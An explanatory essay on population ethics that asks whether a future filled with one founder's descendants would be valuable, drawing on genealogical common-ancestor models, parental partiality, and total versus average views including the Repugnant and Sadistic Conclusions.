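# Whether a future filled with one founder's descendants would be valuable

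## What would a future filled with one founder's descendants be?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people there will be and how well they will live. Its standard examples compare populations by size and quality of life, such as a small happy population and a large drab one. The example here also involves ancestry. Suppose one person, the founder, comes to control most of the resources of the long-term future. The founder could consume them, leave them to people of many families, or use them to create so many of his or her own descendants or copies that they make up nearly everyone who exists.

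People disagree about that last option. To some it looks selfish, because resources that could have served everybody go into a monument to one person, even if that monument is made of people. Others reply that the descendants themselves are what matters. Each has a life that goes well or badly for her, and her ancestry doesn't make her any less a person. Someone might also agree that the descendants' lives have value but object that the lives are too much alike, or that too many other families had to end to make room for them.

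Some of the disagreement comes from the description itself, which fits four quite different futures.

### Four cases

In the mildest version of this future, the founder is *one ancestor among many*. Everyone alive in the far future descends from the founder and also from a very large number of the founder's contemporaries. In this report, a descendant is a new individual who comes from the founder by reproduction, which brings in other ancestors too.

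A *closed family* is a future in which the founder's lineage continues and people outside it leave no descendants. This arrangement is called exclusion. Unless the founder uses cloning, the first children need a second parent, so the family includes that parent's line too and is closed to everyone else. Its members can still differ from one another a good deal, as siblings do.

The population could also include copies, individuals made to match the founder or some other person in mind or body. *Near copies* differ slightly from the original. A clone who grows up in a different household is a near copy in body, though perhaps not in mind. *Exact copies* are qualitatively identical, with the same bodies, memories and experiences, but are still separate individuals. Whether a second exact copy adds any value to the first is a hard question in its own right.

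Copying and exclusion are separate. A founder could copy everyone now alive and exclude nobody, or exclude everyone else and have children in the ordinary way.

### Why one ancestor among many is commonplace

Becoming an ancestor of the whole future population takes no fortune. For most people it takes children and time.

We can see why by counting ancestors backwards, as the anthropologist Hawks does in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, so ten generations back there are 1,024 lines of ancestry, and thirty generations back there are more than a billion. The lines soon outnumber the people alive at the time, so the same people must appear repeatedly, both within one person's family tree and across everyone's.

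In 1999 Joseph Chang, a statistician at Yale, turned this into a theorem using a simple model. The population stays at a constant size *n*, generations do not overlap, and each person's two parents are drawn at random from the whole previous generation. Let *T* be the number of generations back to the most recent common ancestor, the latest person from whom everybody alive descends. Matsen and Evans restate the result in *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* (2008) as the ratio *T* / log₂ *n* converging in probability to 1 as *n* grows. In this model, the most recent common ancestor of a million people lived about 20 generations back, and that of a billion people about 30.

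This only guarantees that somebody is an ancestor of everybody. Chang had a further result that applies to a particular founder. With high probability when *n* is large, every individual who lived about 1.77 log₂ *n* generations ago or earlier and has any living descendants is an ancestor of the entire living population. The most recent time at which this holds is usually called the identical ancestors point.

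The same reasoning applies to the future. Hawks calculates that if the world's population stays near eight billion, then in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, at least one person alive today will be an ancestor of the whole species. After about 58 generations (1.77 times as many), or some 1,750 years at thirty years each, *everyone* alive today whose line had survived would be an ancestor of the whole species if people mated at random.

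In this model, roughly four people in five become ancestors of everyone. The number of children a person has is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 2, so the chance *q* that a line eventually dies out solves *q* = e^(−2(1−*q*)), which gives about 0.20. (Matsen and Evans put the common ancestors at 86 per cent of the population, but their expression, 1 − e^(−2), is the share who have at least one child, and some of those lines die out later.) A founder who simply had children and waited would be a common ancestor along with something like six billion others.

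Real people have children with those who live nearby, speak their language and belong to their class, not with partners chosen at random from the whole planet. To see how much this matters, Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built two models with structured populations. In the simpler one, they divided the world into ten regions, with random mating inside each and one pair of migrants per generation moving between neighbouring regions. They fixed the population at 250 million, about its level in the year 1.

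In the more elaborate one they simulated continents, countries and towns. Each person had one chance to move away from the town of birth, moves to distant countries were less likely than moves to near ones, and travel between continents went through particular ports. Generations overlapped, and birth rates followed historical estimates. A blog post on the two papers, *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006), gives these dates:

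| Model | Most recent common ancestor | Identical ancestors point |
|---|---|---|
| Chang, random mating | about 1100 CE | about 400 CE |
| Rohde and colleagues, ten regions | about 300 BCE | about 3000 BCE |
| Rohde and colleagues, detailed simulation | about 55 CE | about 2000 BCE |
| The same simulation, very conservative settings | about 1415 BCE | about 5353 BCE |

Population structure pushes the dates back by one to several thousand years, much less than one might expect given that people reached Australia some 50,000 years ago. Steve Olson, a science writer and one of the paper's three authors, explains why on his page *Research on Ancestry*. Human mating forms what mathematicians call a small-world network, in which occasional, more or less random links connect tight clusters. Even with few links, the network can behave much like one well-mixed cluster. When a migrant has children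 in a new place, everyone there descends from the migrant's ancestors within some generations.

The result would not hold if any group had truly had no contact with outsiders for ten thousand years, and Rohde and colleagues conceded that nobody knows past migration rates well. Hawks thinks their numbers are probably conservative, because later work on ancient and modern DNA has found repeated large movements of people between and across continents. He gives Tasmania as the strongest case for long isolation. Rising seas cut it off some 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived in the 1600s. British colonists settled there in 1803. Within a century, after disease, murder and forced removal, every remaining descendant of the Aboriginal Tasmanians also had British or other ancestors.

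Genomes provide a partial check on the models. According to *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe*, two Europeans who live at least 2,000 kilometres apart share on average about 1/32 of a genetic common ancestor from the past 1,000 years, about one from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago, and more than ten from 2,000 to 3,000 years ago. These figures count only ancestors who left matching DNA in both people, so the total number of shared ancestors must be larger. The data cover only Europe, a well-connected continent, so they cannot settle what happened in Tasmania.

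### What an ancestor leaves behind

A founder who is everybody's ancestor may also have passed no DNA to many of them. A child receives half of each parent's genome in a limited number of chunks. After enough generations, a person has far more ancestors than chunks, so most of those ancestors contribute no DNA. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations* repeats an earlier remark that a descendant of Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably carries some of his genes, while someone with a single line of descent from Shakespeare, born in 1564, is unlikely to carry any of his.

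Matsen and Evans illustrate an extreme case with a toy population of four people over three generations. One person in the first generation is an ancestor of all four people in the last, but none of the four inherited anything from that person at the place in the genome that the model tracks. Hawks thinks most living people have very likely inherited no DNA from humanity's real common ancestor. Geography widens the gap between being someone's descendant and inheriting their genes. In models of populations spread over space, *Spread of pedigree versus genetic ancestry in spatially distributed populations* finds that the ancestors in a person's family tree spread out like a travelling wave going back in time, while the ancestors who passed on genes spread far more slowly.

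A founder who is one ancestor among many therefore has very little that other people don't. Everyone in the distant future descends from the founder, but they also descend from billions of others, and many may carry none of the founder's DNA. It would be odd to call such a future a selfish waste or a special achievement, because it is the ordinary result of people having children and moving around.

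The futures that people argue over also require either exclusion or copying. Exclusion is hard to maintain. In the ten-region model, one pair migrating between neighbouring regions each generation was enough to join all the family trees. To stay closed for thousands of years, a family would have to prevent even that much migration, or live so far from everyone else that nobody travelled between them. A closed family is therefore very unlikely to arise in a population whose members can meet unless someone arranges it, which is one reason to ask whether exclusion wrongs the people it shuts out.

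If Rohde and colleagues are roughly right, however, everyone alive today has exactly the same ancestors from before a few thousand years ago, so the founder's descendants would have those ancestors too. Exclusion would end only the lines of the excluded people and of any recent ancestors they do not share with the founder.

### Welfare and the three kinds of view

*Welfare* is how well a life goes, as a whole, for the one who lives it. A positive number means the life is worth living, a negative number means it is bad for the one who lives it, and zero means it is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Nobody can measure welfare this exactly, and the numbers are only meant to make comparisons between futures clear.

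An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It differs from a theory of which acts are right, because someone can think that an outcome would be good and that it would be wrong to do what is needed to bring it about.

Three kinds of axiology matter most here. The definitions follow *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023), a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism. On the *total view*, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. For *N* people at an average level *Q*, that is *N* × *Q*, so 100 people at level 10 are as good as 200 people at level 5. On the *average view*, the value of an outcome is the welfare per person, *Q*, so the 100 people at level 10 are the better population.

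*Person-affecting views* hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better *for* someone, and usually that means someone who exists whatever we choose. These views differ over how to treat people who exist in one outcome but not the other, which includes nearly everyone in the founder's case.

### Estate, Family and Mixed

We can apply these views to three imagined outcomes. In each, one hundred people exist now, including the founder. In *Estate*, the founder consumes everything and nobody new is born. In *Family*, the founder's descendants fill the future. In *Mixed*, as many new people are born as in *Family*, but they come from all hundred lineages.

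| Outcome | Founder's welfare | Welfare of each of the other 99 | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | 1,000 | 10 | none |
| Family | 10 | 10 | 10,000 descendants of the founder, each at 12 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 10,000 people from 100 lineages, each at 11 |

The 99 others have a welfare of 10 in every row. That number covers their whole lives, including any sorrow at having no descendants in Estate and Family, so if excluding them is objectionable here, it cannot be because it makes their lives worse. The founder gives up 990 units of welfare by choosing Family or Mixed over Estate. Family and Mixed have the same number of people, and differ only in whose descendants the new people are and in one unit of welfare per new person.

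In Family, the 10,000 are a closed family except where they are described as copies. In Mixed, "from 100 lineages" describes where the new people come from and does not imply 100 separate clans. If the lineages intermarried freely, they would soon merge. For a population of 100, Chang's formula puts the first common ancestor at about seven generations and the identical ancestors point at about twelve, though his theorem concerns large populations and the estimates can be off by a few generations for small ones. Some of the 100 lines would also die out by chance, but the example assumes that all of them last.

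All the figures are stipulated so that the theories disagree about which outcome is best. They are not evidence that one very rich life could have a hundred times the welfare of an ordinary one, or that a founder's descendants would live slightly better than a mixed population.

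## Is spending on one's own descendants selfish waste?

A founder who chooses Family over Estate gives up a great deal, and 10,000 other people get to live. Someone who calls this selfish waste may mean that the founder had a bad motive, that the descendants' lives have no value, or that the resources could have bought something much better. A person can believe any one of these without the others. For example, a donor who pays for a hospital out of vanity may still have spent the money well.

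The claim that the lives have no value is the hardest to defend. A life at level 12 is good for the woman who lives it, and her great-great-grandfather's conceit doesn't make it worse. Some person-affecting views deny that adding good lives ever makes an outcome better, but this applies equally to the 10,000 people in Mixed, so it isn't an objection to descendants in particular.

The charges about motive and about better uses take longer.

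### Whether favouring one's own children is selfish

In the ordinary sense, selfish people put their own welfare ahead of everyone else's. By that standard, Estate is the selfish choice. In Family, the founder ends up no better off than the other 99, even counting any pleasure from starting a dynasty.

Most people also approve of parents who put their own children first, and few would call a mother selfish for paying for her own daughter's piano lessons instead of a stranger's. Arneson reports that most people think such favouritism is morally *required*. *Children, Partiality, and Equality* (2022) takes the milder view that common-sense morality *permits* parents to favour the interests of only their own children.

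Philosophers who worry about parental favouritism mostly worry that it is unfair to other people's children, who get less. *Parental partiality and justice* (2017), an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes a conflict between parents' natural desire to put their children first and a principle of equal concern for everybody's well-being. Unfairness may be a serious complaint, especially against someone who controls most of the world's resources, but it is different from a complaint about selfishness.

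Our approval of parents who favour their children may not extend to the founder. Parents favour children they already have, whereas the founder is deciding whether to create any, and most of the 10,000 would be remote descendants. Arneson notes that even when the relatives already exist, partiality toward extended kin is more controversial than partiality toward one's own children.

The philosopher Simon Keller distinguishes three explanations of why partiality might be justified. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates them with his example of two burning houses. Your parents are in one house and two strangers are in the other, and you have time to reach only one house. On the *projects view*, you should save your parents because they are *yours*, and so have a place in your commitments. On the *relationships view*, you should save them because they are your *parents*, and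 that relationship gives you reasons to. On the *individuals view*, you should save them because they are Mike and Jean, two particular people whose value you are in a position to respond to.

Before the first child is born, the founder has no particular child to respond to. The founder also has no relationship with the descendants, and will never have much of one with most of them. The projects view still applies, because founding a dynasty can be a project like any other, but it depends most on the founder's own concerns. Once there are children, all three views can support favouring them, but they give much less support to creating 10,000 descendants rather than 10,000 other people.

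Suppose a couple learn, after six years, that the hospital sent them home with somebody else's baby. We would expect them to go on loving the girl they raised, and we'd think less of them if they stopped. They love the girl herself, and her ancestry turns out not to matter much. A founder who prefers descendants before any exist can only be attached to the ancestry. This preference isn't greedy, since the founder may spend heavily on it and gain little, but it is still self-centred because it picks people out by their connection to the founder.

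Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. Someone who promotes the good *de re* wants a particular thing that happens to be good, such as helping a friend, and would still want it after learning that something else was better. Someone who promotes the good *de dicto* wants whatever is best, and would switch to the better option. This further distinction between motives matters more for predicting what the founder will do than for blaming anyone.

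A founder who wants happy grandchildren could be doing good in the *de re* sense, and there's nothing sinister about that. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, you might suspect that after long ethical reflection you would choose to spend the money for your partner's birthday present on something else, and you might buy the present anyway. But this founder won't look for better uses of the resources, and may not care when told about them.

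### Desires that do not level off with wealth

One might hope that a sufficiently rich founder would spend most of the money well, whatever the founder's motives. Private comforts lose their appeal as the founder buys more of them. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, and a fortieth is worth very little. The desire to help others levels off more slowly, because there are always more people to help.

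A simple formula shows how strong this effect could be. Let the founder's satisfaction be ln *x* + *my*, where *x* is spending on private comforts, *y* is spending on the general good, and *m* is a small number that measures how much the founder cares about the general good. Another unit spent on comforts adds 1/*x*, while another unit spent on the general good always adds *m*. The founder therefore spends 1/*m* on comforts and everything else on the general good. If *m* is 0.001, private spending stops at 1,000 units. A founder with 10,000 units then spends 90 per cent on the general good, and one with a million spends 99.9 per cent.

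MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this kind of argument has some force, but they deny that self-interested desires have to level off. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 identical blissful copies, twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies like stamps, or want ever more shrines to themselves, knowing that these benefit nobody else. Someone could also want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

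These desires are *linear* in resources, meaning that twice the resources always count for twice as much. In the formula, ln *x* becomes *ax*, so each unit spent on copies or shrines adds the same amount, *a*, no matter how many there are already. If *a* is larger than *m*, the founder spends nothing on the general good, whether the fortune is 10,000 units or ten billion.

Billionaires' giving today offers a little evidence about which formula is closer to the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as only weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous, and it is weak, since nobody today can buy a galaxy or a blissful copy. But those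 purchases would give rich people more ways to spend on private desires, so technology could make the problem worse.

The linear desires have similar motives but very different results. Extra years of bliss add welfare to an existing life, and blissful copies add welfare whether we count them as new people or as the founder again. A shrine or an uninhabited galaxy in a collection adds no one who could enjoy anything. When rivals compete over art installations, any pleasure one gets from being ahead comes partly at the other's expense. "Selfish waste" is a fair description of a galaxy full of shrines, but a strange one for a galaxy full of people who are glad to be alive, even if the motive for both was the same vanity.

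Even a person who wants copies of themselves may have reason to choose something else. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a distant galaxy and choose between simulating themselves and creating something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. If everyone switches to the shared good, they can all be better off by their own standards. However, a founder who owns every galaxy has nobody to bargain with.

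### Value from people who are not aiming at it

If the founder isn't trying to bring about the best outcome, any good that follows is partly a side effect. How much good should we expect from side effects?

In a 2013 essay called *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasted two stories. In one, people want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and so create a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people want the world to be good and use their influence to make it so. Christiano suspected that the people in the second story would produce far more value. He thought they would account for most of it even if they controlled only 1 per cent of the resources.

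For that to be true, a unit of resources in their hands has to produce more than 99 times as much value as a unit in anyone else's. Christiano admitted that his case for such a large gap was mostly hand-waving. He was also judging by his own values, under which a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

His first reason was that self-interested people have little incentive to create as many new people as their resources could support, and a nearly empty universe contains little happiness. His second was that they have no particular incentive to make sure the new people are the kind who enjoy life. The future might contain minds that crave survival but feel no joy, or consist mostly of machinery that feels nothing.

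The point about numbers is decisive against Estate on Christiano's values, because nobody new is born. It has much less force against Family, because a founder who wants descendants wants a population, which Christiano thought self-interest would fail to supply.

The point about what kind of people they are depends on what the founder wants. Christiano thought that wanting people with some trait to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish, provided the trait has no moral significance. Descent from the founder looks like such a trait, so a founder who wants *flourishing* descendants would be fairly close to an altruist. A founder who only wants a great many descendants, or copies, has no reason to object if they are miserable, and any happiness they have is a side effect.

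Christiano was optimistic overall because he expected the preferences of patient people to dominate in time. People who care about the distant future save more and may have more children to influence it. He also thought humanity's long-range preferences were fairly decent, perhaps ten times worse than his own by his standards but probably not a thousand times worse.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, challenges both the prediction and the optimism. He models competing groups with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

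d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which it propagates, and *f̄* is the average rate. A group grows as a share of the population whenever it propagates faster than average.

In one run, patient people who share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent of the population with a rate of 1.5. Equally patient fanatics start at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group grows to just over 20 per cent of the population, then its share shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford thinks it implausible that either group would keep a constant advantage, and concludes that nobody should be confident about which will prevail. He adds that people who understand how uncertain they are may hesitate to take drastic action, while people with short-term aims can change the distant future without trying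 to.

Crawford's examples of fanatics are religious, political and ethnic, but someone determined to fill the future with a single family would fit the model just as well, so selection for patience doesn't weed out dynasties. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly observe, in discussing saving and having children, that values that give full weight to the far future can still be self-interested.

All of this concerns who will end up in control, which we have already assumed in the founder's case. Crawford doesn't dispute Christiano's original contrast between people who aim at value and people who aim at something else. He gives no reason to think the second group will produce as much value as the first.

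Crawford's critique makes the contrast less sharp, because he argues that well-meaning people could have complete control and still fail. They might build AI systems that don't share their values, or commit the world to values they would have rejected after more thought. If people who aim at a good future often miss, aiming has less of an advantage over not aiming. But Crawford also thinks there are many ways for the future to go badly and fewer for it to go well. If he's right, someone who isn't aiming at a good future is even less likely to reach one.

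### How closely self-interest follows the overall good

People who pursue their own interests can greatly benefit others as a side effect. Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker look after their own interests. Very few people in history set out to make the whole world richer, but it became vastly richer anyway because both sides of a trade can gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether, in the same way, a future in which people pursue their own good could be close to the best possible.

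They think it could if two assumptions held. The first is that the value of an outcome depends only on the total welfare in it. The second is a theory they call meta-ethical hedonism, which holds that goodness is a property of conscious experiences and that we can encounter it directly. Encountering it tends to make us believe that the experience is good. People who looked for what was best for themselves would then find the same kinds of experience, recognise their value, and want more of them. Their combined welfare would be close to the highest possible total.

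MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in both assumptions but don't think anyone should be confident in either. Even together, the assumptions aren't quite enough, because the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, much as a bat couldn't learn what it's like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interested people would then have no reason to create those experiences, since someone else would enjoy them.

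MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that without the assumptions, self-interest leaves too much out. It doesn't lead people to create good lives that bring them no benefit, and it might lead them to create poor ones that do, such as the lives of digital servants. Natural beauty may be valuable without being good for anyone. On some egalitarian views, benefiting people who are already well off can make the outcome worse. People may also fail to pursue their own good. Even if pleasure were all that mattered, many would refuse to become machines for feeling it, perhaps reasonably.

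Wanting descendants fills one of these gaps, because it gives the founder a reason to create lives that the founder won't live. The problem of alien experiences remains. If the descendants have to be recognisably like the founder, they can't be whatever kind of being would have the best life.

A toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* depends on this point. After an auction of space resources, distant galaxies go to two sorts of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill them with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want something incompatible with that, such as untouched space, human-like minds or copies of themselves, and they value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, and the two groups are equally rich on average, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of the available value. With equal numbers of each, half the value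 is lost.

That formula gives a rival's galaxies no value, even when they are full of happy copies. A footnote explains that the model assumes the most flourishing minds are far more valuable than human-like ones. We can relax this assumption by letting *r* be the value of a rival's galaxy as a fraction of a bodhisattva's. The future then achieves (*B* + *rR*)/(*B* + *R*) of the best possible value. With one bodhisattva and one rival, that is a half if *r* is 0, and three quarters if *r* is a half. When a single founder owns everything and wants descendants, *B* is 0 and the formula reduces to *r*, so the future's value depends only on how good the descendants' kind of life is compared with the best kind.

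### Very good, and still a small fraction of the best

There is a case that *r* would be small. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that most good futures fall far short of the best ones. They define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best* future has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50 per cent.

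They define these percentages using gambles, with extinction valued at zero. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than the second for certain. Suppose we count only the new people in Family, whose welfare adds up to 120,000, and another use of the same resources would have produced 12 million. Family then has 1 per cent of the value of that use. On the total view, a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of the better use and a 98 per cent chance that nobody new is born would be preferable to Family for certain.

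This is a severe judgement on Family compared with the best future, but each of its 10,000 lives is still at 12. A future can be wonderful for everybody in it and still be a small fraction as good as the best, because the best is enormous. People who read "1 per cent" as "nearly worthless" are treating a ratio as a description of what the lives are like.

One reason the gap might be so large is that value may behave like a product of several factors rather than a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model whose figures correspond to five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is about 7 per cent of the score of one at the 99.9th percentile (about 0.48). Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a population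 of happy, free clones, which could do well on most counts and still fall far short because it lacks diversity.

The model has this result built in, since multiplying fractions always makes them smaller. If happiness, freedom and diversity are added instead, a poor score on one lowers the total much less. So the model shows how a single flaw could greatly reduce the future's value, without establishing that it does.

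Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that some uses of resources may produce far more value per unit than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect exaggeration, and it's hard to know what people mean when they call one feeling twice as strong as another. But if such differences exist between people with very similar brains, minds designed differently might differ much more. A founder who insists on human-like descendants would give up any experiences beyond the human range.

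How much this matters depends on whether value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If it does, a future comes close to the best feasible value only if almost all resources go to nearly the best use, and very few possible futures meet that condition. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

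Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a solar system full of free and wonderfully happy people. Someone who finds that absurd might prefer a view with a ceiling on how much value humanity can add. If the ceiling is low enough, and applies to the total after bad things are subtracted from good things, a large and happy family could come close to it without being the best use of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of view is hard to defend, and that most other views with a ceiling are nearly as demanding as views without one.

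However, comparing Family with the best use of resources doesn't give a founder a reason to choose Mixed instead. A hundred lineages with ordinary human aims would probably miss the best use too, and in this example their members live slightly less well than the founder's descendants. Whether the spending is wasteful depends on what else the founder might actually have done with the resources. If the alternative was a galaxy of shrines, having descendants is a great improvement. If the founder would otherwise have given the resources to someone with a reasonable chance of finding the best use for them, and who was trying to, then choosing a future full of happy descendants could mean giving up a great deal of value.

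## What do total and average views say?

On the total and average views, the value of an outcome depends only on how many people ever live and how well each of their lives goes. The three outcomes compare as follows when we count the hundred existing people along with the new ones.

| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | 100 | 1,990 | 19.90 |
| Family | 10,100 | 121,000 | 11.98 |
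| Mixed | 10,100 | 111,000 | 10.99 |

On the total view, Family is best and Estate is far behind. On the average view, Estate is best. Family ranks above Mixed on both views, which always agree when the populations being compared are the same size, as these two are.

Both calculations weigh everyone's welfare equally, regardless of ancestry. Spears and Stefánsson (2021) make this explicit in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* with an axiom they call anonymity: if two people swap welfare levels, the outcome is exactly as good as before. Family beats Mixed by 10,000 units only because 10,000 lives each go one unit better. If the mixed population lived at 12 and the founder's descendants at 11, Mixed would win by the same margin.

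Someone who accepts the total or average view can still think that ancestry matters in some way. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that these comparisons usually hold other possible values fixed, such as desert or a shared culture. For example, someone could add up welfare as the total view does and still think Family is worse than Mixed because it is unfair to the excluded lines.

The average view favours Estate because the founder's high welfare is averaged over so few people. The founder's luxuries add 990 units to one life, which raises the average of a hundred people by 9.9, to 19.9. Descendants at 12 cannot bring the average above 12, however many there are. All 10,000 would need a welfare of about 20 to match Estate. Yet nobody in Estate has a welfare near 19.9, since 99 people are at 10 and one is at 1,000.

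The average has to cover everyone who ever lives. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) points out that an average over only the people alive at a given time implies it would have been better if everyone except the best-off had dropped dead. On Parfit's version, an early death makes a good life worse, which lowers the average. The founder therefore can't improve Estate by killing the other 99. But Estate would have had a much higher score, 1,000, if they had never been born.

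### A crowd of barely good lives

On the total view, Family would be better than Estate even if the descendants weren't happy. If each of the 10,000 lived at only 0.1, they would have 1,000 units between them, ten more than the founder gives up. With 1.3 million descendants at 0.1, the total would be 130,000 units, more than the 120,000 of the original, flourishing family.

Parfit called the general result the *Repugnant Conclusion*. However large and happy a population is, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He imagined lives without suffering that contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes". The total welfare in these lives can still be enormous, just as the most milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that hold one drop each. So on the total view, a founder who cared only about numbers might bring about a better outcome than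 one who raised a smaller and much happier family.

One reply is that crowding is a poor way to produce welfare, because people need a good deal of food, shelter and care before their lives are worth living at all. Suppose that *r* units of resources give a person a welfare of 10 ln *r*, so that one unit brings a life just to zero. With *R* units, the founder can support *R*/*r* people, and total welfare is (*R*/*r*) × 10 ln *r*. This is largest when *r* is about 2.7, which gives everyone a welfare of 10. A founder who gave each person only 1.01 units would have 2.7 times as many descendants as one who maximized total welfare, but only about one thirty-seventh of the total welfare. On these assumptions, the total view implies that the founder should not simply maximize the number of descendants.

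Parfit made the point about overhead himself, but he didn't think it answered the objection. He gave the example of someone who believes that only the relief of suffering matters. That person must regret that we can't painlessly destroy all life on Earth, and our inability to do it doesn't make the belief more plausible. Similarly, if a crowd of drab lives would be a bad outcome, a theory that ranks it above a flourishing family is wrong even if no one can create the crowd.

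Other defenders of the total view question the intuition. *Population Ethics* suggests that we can't grasp how very many small amounts add up, and that we may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one, though by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. We may also imagine ourselves as members of each population and pick the one we would rather join. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't remove the intuition for everyone, since a person can understand that the lives are good and still think that 1.3 million of them are worse than 10,000 excellent ones.

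The strongest defence comes from an argument of Parfit's that doesn't assume the total view. Imagine 10,000 descendants at a welfare level of 12, and another 10,000 people at 6 across an ocean nobody has crossed. It's hard to believe that the second group's existence makes things worse, since their lives are good and they harm no one. Now suppose everyone in both groups is at 10 instead. Total welfare rises from 180,000 to 200,000, inequality disappears, and those who were worse off gain more than the others lose. That looks like an improvement. If both judgments are right, 20,000 people at 10 can't be worse than the original 10,000 at 12. Repeating the steps with larger additions leads to the same conclusion about a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

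Parfit called this the *Mere Addition Paradox* because most people accept each step but reject the result. Anyone who rejects the result has to say either that the people across the ocean should never have existed, or that a loss to the best-off matters more than a larger gain to the worst-off.

Another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to deny that all welfare lies on one scale. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a *lexical* total view, on which each life has a pair of scores (*a*, *b*). The score *a* measures higher goods, perhaps autonomy, art and understanding, and *b* measures ordinary pleasures. We add up each score separately and compare the *b* totals only when the *a* totals are equal. A family with any higher goods is then better than a crowd with none, however large the crowd is. A serious drawback is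 that, in its simplest form, this view also implies that one descendant with a little of the higher goods could outweigh any number of people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing.

### Suffering lives and ancient Egyptians

The Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow from the average view, because extra people can't make up for a lower average. But the average view implies strange things about which new people make things better.

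Suppose the founder could create new people without giving up any of the luxuries of Estate. Adding 10,000 descendants at 12 would lower the average from 19.9 to 12.08. Adding ten people in torment, each at −50, would lower it only to 13.55. So on the average view, it would be better to add the ten people in torment. This is an example of what philosophers call the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding lives that are bad for the people living them can be better than adding good lives.

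The name is a little unfair here, since the ten miserable lives still make the outcome worse. What's odd is how badly the view rates the 10,000 good ones. But the average view can also count adding miserable lives as an improvement. Parfit imagined sadistic tyrants who torture nearly everyone and promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children.

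Most population ethicists find this extremely implausible. Non-philosophers seem less sure. Mogensen reports that when he and some colleagues asked people to compare concrete populations, participants tended to approve of adding people with negative welfare if this raised the average, even when the new people's suffering was close to the worst imaginable. When asked about such additions in the abstract, participants gave them a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 was neutral. This is weak support for the average view, since participants leaned towards the additions when comparing concrete populations but against them in the abstract.

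A different problem is that the average also depends on people whom the founder can't affect. Suppose a million people lived before the example began, with an average welfare of 5. Counting them too, the average is about 5.00 in Estate and 5.07 in Family, so Family is now better. If their average welfare had been 15 instead, the overall average would be 15.00 in Estate and 14.97 in Family, and Estate would be better again. Whether the founder's luxuries are better than 10,000 new lives would therefore depend on how well off these earlier people were.

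*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces this objection to Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981, and to Parfit, who illustrated it with ancient Egyptians. How well ancient Egyptians lived seems irrelevant to whether it would be good to have a baby now.

The philosopher Grill has tried to defend the average view by averaging only over people born at about the same time and then adding up the averages. The Egyptians then drop out of the calculation, but the size of each generation does too. Ten generations at 12 would contribute 120 whether each had 1,000 descendants or one. Tarsney and colleagues object that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant as ancestors. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have had no reason to care how well people in Egypt were doing, even those alive at the time.

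They also show that moving a birth from one period to another can raise the sum even when everyone's life gets worse. Suppose two people are born in one period, with welfare of 21 and 31, and a third is born in the next, with 11. The averages, 26 and 11, add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in the later period instead, and everyone is one unit worse off. The averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45, so Grill's formula counts the change as an improvement. The ordinary average view has no implication this bad for a fixed group of people.

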